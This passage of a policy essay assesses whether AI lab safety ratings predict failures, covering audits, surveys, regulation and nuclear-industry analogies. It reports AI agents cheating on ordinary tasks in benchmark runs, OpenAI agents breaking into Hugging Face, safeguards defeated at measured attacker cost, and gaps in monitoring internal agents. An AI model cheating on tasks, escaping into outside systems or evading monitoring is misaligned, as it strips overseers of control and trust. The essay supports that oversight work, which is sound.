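OpenAI also led Risk Assessment in the Summer 2026 edition. In October, the evaluation group METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how the company monitored its internal agents. Internal monitoring belongs to a different domain, Existential Safety, where OpenAI had a D+. Reviewers had also criticised OpenAI for finishing some outside tests only after a period of broad internal use. The full report would therefore have given readers some warning that the headline did not.

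The D+ was a weak warning, though, because it was also the joint best grade in the domain. The institute has said in every edition that no company is ready to control more advanced systems. The two-page summary of the Summer 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), describes a "striking lack of commitment" in many areas, above all on loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in fits that assessment well, but low grades for everyone don't help a reader predict which company's agents will escape next. The grades may also reflect a strict panel, since Axios points out that several of its members are prominent for their concerns about advanced AI.

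METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

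That matters for the Index because its reviewers work mostly from public evidence, and they gave Anthropic, the top-ranked company, their highest grade for Information Sharing. In at least this respect, the public record made Anthropic look better than it was. The gap between the public record and actual practice might be even larger at a company that publishes little, but finding out would require the same kind of inspection.

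### Failures that only some companies can have

Judging the Index by counting withdrawn pause pledges, protest resignations and weaknesses reported by METR would penalise companies that made promises, hired people worried about safety and admitted inspectors, so these events don't show that the Index ranks companies in reverse order. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety framework, so they have no pause pledge in one to withdraw. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which makes a protest resignation from one unlikely. METR can report weaknesses only at companies that give it access.

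Outside reviewers also cannot see some failures at the time they rate a lab. The Future of Life Institute describes reports that 12 OpenAI employees flagged a user's conversations with ChatGPT as a sign of imminent danger to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account instead. Eight months later, in 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. The company said at first that the account had not met its threshold for contacting the police, which was a credible or imminent plan. After its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, it made its criteria more flexible.

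Since the attack came before June 2026, OpenAI must have made its decision by early October 2025, before the Winter edition's cut-off. The reviewers who gave OpenAI a C+ for governance could not have known that managers had reportedly overruled a dozen worried employees. They might have found out by surveying those employees about what happened the last time someone raised an alarm.

### Do safer models come from higher-ranked labs?

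Comparing labs by testing their models depends less on promises and publicity. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four models in July 2026 and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* followed in December. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's page gives results for the newest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the launch, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds figures for Anthropic, xAI and another Google model.

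| Company | Index score, Summer 2026 | Estimated cost of defeating safeguards | Share of runs in which agents cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | More than $14,000 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | More than $14,000 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Less than $300 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | $58 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

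The safeguard results match the order of the Index, except that FAR.AI could not separate the top two. The Index had already ranked the four companies in that order in Summer 2025, before the Grok images and a year before FAR.AI's tests. The match is encouraging, but a random ranking would have had a 1 in 12 chance of matching too, since 2 of the 24 possible orders fit these results.

An earlier test of models might also have predicted FAR.AI's result just as well. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led its safety ranking of the most advanced models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro trailed other leading systems. Anyone who expected that pattern to continue would have predicted much of FAR.AI's result without a panel of experts. The ranking also isn't independent of Current Harms, which uses the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks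 as part of its evidence.

The cheating results match the Index less closely. OpenAI's models did better than Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind had both a fairly honest model and the worst one in the table, 55 percentage points apart. A single score for a company's culture can't explain that gap, which presumably has more to do with how and when the company trained each model.

The Index does not cover NVIDIA, but Stelling and colleagues had given the company's safety framework their highest score for risk awareness, 75 per cent. The framework's wording was a poor guide to how NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL performed in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026. Attempts to break the model succeeded 11.4 per cent of the time, the highest rate among the 24 models tested; the lowest was 0.3 per cent. The test may not show how safe Nemotron is in use, because it is an open model that other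 firms can run with their own safeguards.

Open models complicate all these comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another safety index in December, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its testers run closed models through the developer's own service, but run open models without separate safety filters, to imitate a determined attacker. This is realistic, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off, though it means the score partly reflects the decision to publish the model. Mistral made a related complaint to Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open models whose users are meant to add their own controls.

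### Why nine companies are too few

A formal test would rank the companies by their grades and again by their later safety record, then calculate how closely the two orders agree. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks, the rank correlation for nine companies without ties is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 120

The correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so the squared differences in rank can add up to no more than 36. A single company could push the sum past that limit. If the top-ranked company had the worst record and the other eight kept their order, the sum would be 72 (8² for the leader and 1 for each of the others) and the correlation would be only 0.40.

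A study of nine companies would almost certainly miss a modest relationship between Index scores and later failures. If the Index predicted failures as well as safety climate surveys predict injuries, with a correlation of about 0.24, the study would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a significant result. An 80 per cent chance would require more than 130 companies, many times the number that develop the most advanced models.

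Deciding what counts as a safety record is just as hard. The incident sheet in the Summer 2026 edition lists five cases for OpenAI, all involving deaths, and one for Mistral, in which hackers stole the company's own code. A raw count would make OpenAI, which ranked second, look the most dangerous, and Mistral, which ranked last, look among the safest. Dividing incidents by the number of users would correct for OpenAI's size, but not for the greater press attention it gets.

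Chatbot harms may also be a poor guide to the catastrophes that worry many of the reviewers, just as slips and cuts were a poor guide to explosions at Texas City. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C for Current Harms in Summer 2026, yet FAR.AI found that getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's model would cost at least 45 times as much as on Google's. xAI, however, received an F for Current Harms and also had weak safeguards.

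### A forecast test for future editions

Future editions would allow a better test of the ratings if a researcher fixed the method in advance. The researcher would use the grades as first published and count only what happened after the evidence cut-off. The main outcome could be how each company's next model performs on tests like FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's. These tests produce results for every company, whether or not the results make the news, and Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so developers can't train their models on them.

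The researcher would then make two forecasts for each company, one using only the previous model's test results and the company's past incidents, and another that also used its Index grades. For xAI's next model, for example, the first forecast might be that agents will again cheat in about half of their runs. If the grades made the forecasts more accurate across all the companies, the Index would have incremental validity. Repeating the test without the Current Harms grades would show whether the reviewers' judgements of frameworks and governance improved the forecasts by themselves.

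Serious incidents and broken pledges could be secondary outcomes. People who don't know the grades should judge how serious each incident was, and the researcher should count broken pledges as a share of the pledges each company had made.

Even this would take time, because two editions a year covering nine companies produce only 18 forecasts annually. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 would require about 29 forecasts, which would take less than two years to collect. For a correlation of 0.24, it would take more than seven years. Both estimates are too optimistic, because forecasts for the same company in successive editions are not independent.

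Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth in the Summer 2026 edition can be treated as a forecast and checked against its next models. The company rose after answering the survey it had skipped in Winter 2025, and it also published a fuller safety framework. If Meta has become more careful, its next models should do better on independent tests than its earlier ones and gain on the models of the companies it overtook. These improvements are unlikely if it has only disclosed more.

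## Can ratings guide policy before a failure happens?

Regulators can't wait for several catastrophes to learn which AI labs are careless, so they can't rely on labs' records to prevent the disasters that worry lawmakers most. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), three American states define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Judging labs by their records instead of by ratings might work for common harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, because they happen often enough to count.

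### How little a clean record proves

Suppose every lab has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in any year. One lab operating for one year is a lab-year, and the probability of n lab-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For example, nine labs with four clean years each provide 36 lab-years, so the upper bound is 3/36, or about 8 per cent a year. If the risk were that high, the chance of a catastrophe at at least one of the nine labs in the following year would be 53 per cent. The true risk may be far lower, but four clean years are too few to establish that. Bringing the bound down to 1 per cent would take about 33 clean years at each of the nine labs.

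The record is even less useful for telling the labs apart. A lab with a 1 per cent yearly risk of failure has a 96 per cent chance of going four years without one, and a lab with an 8 per cent yearly risk still has a 72 per cent chance. Four years without a failure therefore raise the odds that a lab has the lower risk by only about a third.

The calculation also depends on the risk staying the same. Labs replace their models every few months, so much of a four-year record would cover models weaker than those now in use. A regulator who wants to act in time needs evidence of how a lab behaves before anything goes wrong.

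### Audits with inside access

An auditor with access to a lab's staff and records can look for that evidence directly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company that made it. For example, an auditor who tested only a lab's well-protected public chatbot could miss a greater danger if the lab's own researchers used a version with wider permissions and fewer safeguards.

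They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
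| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work; selective use of favourable test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

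At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what it does, so they can learn little about its culture. At level 2, they interview staff in several departments and compare the written policy with release checklists and records of how concerns moved up the company. An auditor could pick a lab's last five launches, for example, and find out what happened each time a safety test produced a bad result. Auditors formally assess safety culture only at level 3.

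Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

Inside access helps, since METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic exposed weaknesses that the companies' public documents did not. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

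The main weakness is that the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but they are frank about what the cheaper audits would miss.

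Auditors also read the news, so a lab's reputation could influence them as it can influence the Index's reviewers. They can reduce this problem by randomly choosing which launches to examine, instead of starting with the ones that led to scandals.

### Testing what people do

Records show how staff handled past problems, but an auditor can also stage a problem and watch how they respond. The auditor might arrange, with the agreement of two board members, for an engineer to report that colleagues had run a safety test on the wrong version of a model. The auditor would then note how long it took for anyone to investigate, whether the launch waited, and how managers treated the engineer. The result can't be a reaction to harm, because none has occurred.

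Planted reports also produce evidence much faster than waiting for catastrophes. If a lab handles all 30 of 30 planted reports properly, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the share it mishandles. A large lab could collect those 30 results in a year, and they would all be about that lab. Even ten would expose a lab that ignores half of all reports, because its chance of handling all ten properly is about one in a thousand.

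Drills can test other habits. An auditor might announce that an AI agent has gained unauthorized access to systems, and time how long staff take to cut it off. OpenAI faced a real emergency of this kind in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

These tests are artificial, though. A lab that investigates a minor report in a quiet week may still ignore a serious one when a rival launches a new model. The most informative time to plant a report is therefore just before an important launch, when a false alarm is also most disruptive. Staff who learn about the planted reports may start treating every awkward message as a test, and some will resent the deception. Managers who know the date of a drill can rehearse. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at level 4, so audits at the levels now within reach would give labs plenty of warning.

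Nobody knows yet whether labs that do well on such tests later have fewer failures. But two auditors who watched the same drill should agree on how long it took, which gives the tests a clear advantage over a panel's grades.

### Asking the staff

An anonymous survey is cheaper than planting reports and can reach every employee. Outsiders should run it, because employees may doubt that a survey from human resources is anonymous. The outsiders could keep individual answers to themselves and release only totals for groups large enough that no one could be identified. They would need to repeat the survey every few months, because the chemical company's survey seemed to quickly lose its ability to predict serious incidents.

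Survey results are harder to trust once they have consequences. Suppose a regulator adopts the Future of Life Institute's benchmark, under which 70 per cent of staff should feel able to raise concerns, and inspects every lab that falls below it. A lab where 65 per cent feel able to do so would pass if one in seven of those who don't changed their answer. Managers could encourage this without threatening anyone. They could hold a meeting before the survey to explain how failing would affect the share price, which would give employees who own shares a reason to answer differently.

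Companies can also try to change the measure. In NRC's *External Stakeholder Survey Results*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the nuclear regulator's numerical performance indicators had missed long-standing breakdowns at the Davis-Besse plant. It also said plant owners campaigned to revise thresholds and definitions until all performance scored green, the best colour. This is one critic's account, but an AI lab negotiating over the wording of a survey question would have the same incentive.

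A regulator can give a lab less reason to coach its staff by attaching no penalty to the survey and using it only to decide what to inspect. It also helps to ask about events that leave a record. Employees could report how many planned safety tests their team skipped before its last launch, and an inspector could compare their answers with the computer logs. If the staff report none and the logs show five, the regulator has learned something important about the lab, whether the staff were coached or didn't know about the skipped tests.

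### Powers that bind executives

An assessor can also find out who can stop a launch, whether the chief executive can overrule them, and whether the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety without the board's consent. The answers are in company charters, employment contracts and the law, so they depend much less on anyone's opinion of the lab.

The weakness of rating powers that exist on paper is that people may never use them. A board that has approved every launch may have overseen a very careful company or been unwilling to refuse. An assessor should therefore ask for examples of a power's use, and treat a power no one has used as unproven.

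### What the law requires now

None of the main laws and codes on advanced AI uses a culture score. The table shows the status of four of them in December 2026.

| Law or code | Status | Requirements closest to safety culture |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Promote a "healthy risk culture" |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
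| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection, annual independent audit |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks from them, and the Code gives companies practical guidance on how to comply, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Measure 8.3 of the Code deals with culture, and lists these examples of a healthy one:

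- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff
- people can discuss and challenge decisions about risk
- staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports
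- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year
- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks

The list combines practices, survey results and outcomes. It resembles the evidence for the Index's reporting culture indicator, but has no weights or pass mark. The Code doesn't specify who should run the surveys or what share of staff has to feel comfortable. Since the items are only examples, a company could argue that it has a healthy culture without showing all of them. The Code is more definite elsewhere. For example, one way to meet its standard on responsibilities includes having a senior executive monitor risk and keeping that person out of research and product development, which an inspector can check quickly.

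The state laws focus on documents, reports and protection for employees, and don't mention a healthy culture. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025 (Center Forward, 2026). Brookings describes California's approach as choosing transparency and disclosure over direct control of what companies can build. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was removed from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry.

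Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law.

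The audit comes closest to examining culture in its detailed assessment of internal controls, which includes the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for safety. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to consider whether those people have enough authority and resources. That is worth asking inside a lab, and outside reviewers can rarely find the answer.

The audit otherwise checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the company's own framework. A vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's original framework, which referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction. Reasonable observers could disagree about when a model had reached that point, and an auditor would also have trouble deciding. Pistillo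 recommends that standards bodies define a common set of warning signs, so that different observers would reach the same conclusion about the same model.

Companies may also rewrite their frameworks. An Illinois law will require them to publish any important change within 30 days and justify it. If the law had applied when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause, they would have had to explain the change but could still have made it.

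The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and $3 million for later violations. Bad publicity might cost more, but the company may redact the audit report before publishing it, and even state officials receive a redacted copy.

These laws may not last in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that would override state AI laws for three years. However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a growing consensus that developers should have to publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. A company deciding whether to build its safety procedures around the Illinois audit can't be sure the audit will still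 exist in 2028.

### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

American nuclear companies have attached consequences to safety assessments for decades. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another's plants. INPO scores each site from 1 (best) to 4 and does not publish the results. When its reviewers find a large enough gap, they document its causes and work with the plant to close it, as an INPO executive explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

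The evaluations also affect insurance premiums, so a plant with a poor score can pay more without having had an accident. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds that the insurer that plant owners jointly own requires its members to belong to INPO.

Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing more than offset this effect. Critics of using insurance as regulation cite insurers who underpriced risks to win customers, and others who encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

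Opinions of INPO are mostly favourable. Trout's 2024 paper reports that commentators have found it very effective and able to put considerable pressure on its members. But it is hard to tell how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, credits two decades of better performance to several causes, including the companies' own culture, a strong regulator and INPO. The effect of the premiums is even harder to isolate. Outsiders also can't easily test whether the scores predicted trouble, because the scores are secret.

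The system has had at least one serious failure. INPO had been evaluating plants for about two decades when workers discovered the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, objects that the big utilities control INPO and that it has become obsessed with paperwork. He says a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium.

Whether AI labs would accept something similar depends partly on how they see one another. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that nuclear companies supported INPO because they recognised that any one company's actions affected them all. An AI disaster could damage every lab's reputation in the same way. But AI labs also compete for customers, and Google might be reluctant to let OpenAI's engineers examine its unreleased models. Trout expects that labs and insurers won't arrange this by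 themselves, and proposes a legal requirement for catastrophe insurance that encourages a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover the few leading developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

The premium would reflect a lab's past incidents, so a regulator might treat a high one as a warning but could not conclude from it that the lab had a poor culture.

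### What a warning can justify

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also rates plants and responds to a bad rating in stages. It places reactors in five performance levels and increases its inspections when a plant's performance declines (NRC, 2012). For 2025, it put five of the country's 95 reactors in the second-best level, according to *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category* (Davies, 2026). Those five faced extra inspections and had to correct the problems, but they did not have to shut down because of the rating.

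A worked example shows why a moderate response often makes sense. Suppose that 5 per cent of labs will have a serious failure in the next year. A rating flags 60 per cent of those labs as unsafe, and it also flags 20 per cent of the labs that won't fail. Out of 1,000 imaginary labs, the results would be:

| | Will fail | Won't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 760 | 780 |
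| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A flagged lab has a 30/220 chance of failing, or about 14 per cent, compared with 20/780, or about 2.6 per cent, for an unflagged lab. The rating separates the labs quite well, since flagged labs are about five times as likely to fail. Yet 86 per cent of flagged labs do not fail, because safe labs far outnumber failing ones and some are flagged by mistake.

Suppose that a failure costs $1 billion and that a level 2 audit costs $1 million and would prevent half of the failures. Auditing a flagged lab would avoid an expected loss of about $68 million (0.136 × 0.5 × $1 billion), far more than the audit costs. Closing the lab for a year would avoid an expected loss of about $136 million. But a developer large enough to be covered by the state laws has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the leading labs have far more. Revenue is only a rough guide to what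 the public would lose, since customers could switch to a rival, but the closure would probably cost more than it saved. About six in seven labs closed this way would not have failed if left open.

The result depends heavily on how bad a failure could be. If closing a lab costs $500 million, closure breaks even when a failure would cost about $3.7 billion. Someone who thinks a lab could cause human extinction will consider a 14 per cent chance of failure intolerable. But an audit would usually still be the better first step, because it would show whether this lab was one of the dangerous ones. If the failure might come before the audit ends, the regulator could restrict the lab's riskiest work in the meantime.

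An audit can change the odds a great deal. Say it finds serious defects at 80 per cent of the labs that will fail and 10 per cent of those that won't. Among the 220 flagged labs, it would find serious defects at 24 that will fail and 19 that won't, so a flagged lab with serious defects has a 56 per cent chance of failing. A regulator could reasonably delay that lab's launch until it had fixed the defects. This figure holds only if the auditors and the raters make unrelated mistakes. If knowing about the poor rating influenced the auditors, the true figure would be lower, so the regulator shouldn't tell them the rating.

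Once a flag leads to an audit, labs will try to avoid being flagged, and any that succeed without becoming safer would weaken the rating. If half of the 30 dangerous labs in the flagged group avoided a flag by improving only their paperwork, the group would contain 15 dangerous labs and 190 false alarms. A flagged lab's chance of failing would fall to about 7 per cent, not much above the 5 per cent average for all labs.

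In the example, inspecting only flagged labs would also miss 20 of the 50 dangerous ones. A regulator with thousands of companies to watch would have to accept some such misses. But only about nine companies lead AI development, and auditing all of them at $1 million each would cost $9 million. Under the same assumptions, auditing a lab without a flag avoids an expected loss of about $13 million, so the lack of a flag is a poor reason to skip any of the nine. The rating could still help to decide which lab to audit first, or which needs a longer and deeper audit, especially while qualified auditors are scarce.

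These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often a rating of AI labs flags the ones that later fail. If a rating flagged 20 per cent of both the labs that later fail and those that don't, a flagged lab would have the same 5 per cent risk of failure as any other.

### Act on ratings or regulate practices?

People who want regulators to act on imperfect ratings can argue that regulators would often have no warning otherwise. An unnecessary audit wastes some money and staff time, while a missed catastrophe may be irreversible. Ratings can also adapt faster than rules, because a panel that learns of a new danger can ask every lab about it in the next edition, whereas a legislature may need years to pass a rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar argument for transparency, saying that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.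 Some of what matters also can't be made compulsory, since a law that requires a lab to have a reporting channel can't make an engineer willing to admit a mistake.

The opposing view is that regulators should require particular practices and check that labs follow them. They then wouldn't need to know whether a lab's safety culture grade reflects its culture, its reputation or a recent scandal. Regulators can check whether outside experts tested a model before its launch, and a company accused of breaking the rule can produce the records. It has no comparable way to contest a D from seven reviewers whose individual grades are secret. A required test also protects the public when a lab's leaders are reluctant to run it.

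Lawmakers can write rules only against dangers they have thought of, and companies can satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose. KLD's ratings of environmental programmes failed to predict pollution, which suggests that a company can have the right programmes and still be unsafe. The Illinois approach of checking a company against its own framework is more flexible, but it lets the company choose much of the standard.

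The case for basing penalties on practices is much stronger than the case for basing them on ratings. A 14 per cent chance of failure justifies investigating a lab but not punishing it, and fines based on grades would give labs a strong incentive to raise their grades rather than improve safety. Ratings are easier to justify when they lead only to closer scrutiny. If a survey finds that one lab's engineers are afraid to report skipped tests, for example, the regulator could send inspectors to examine the test logs and interview the last few people who complained. If the inspectors find retaliation, the lab can face legal penalties for it without the survey score being used as evidence.

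The audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 could also show whether the existing ratings are good enough for even that role. Auditors will have to assess internal controls at every large developer the law covers, including those with low grades. A researcher could compare the auditors' findings with the Index grades published before each audit, if the companies don't redact the parts about who had the authority to stop a launch.
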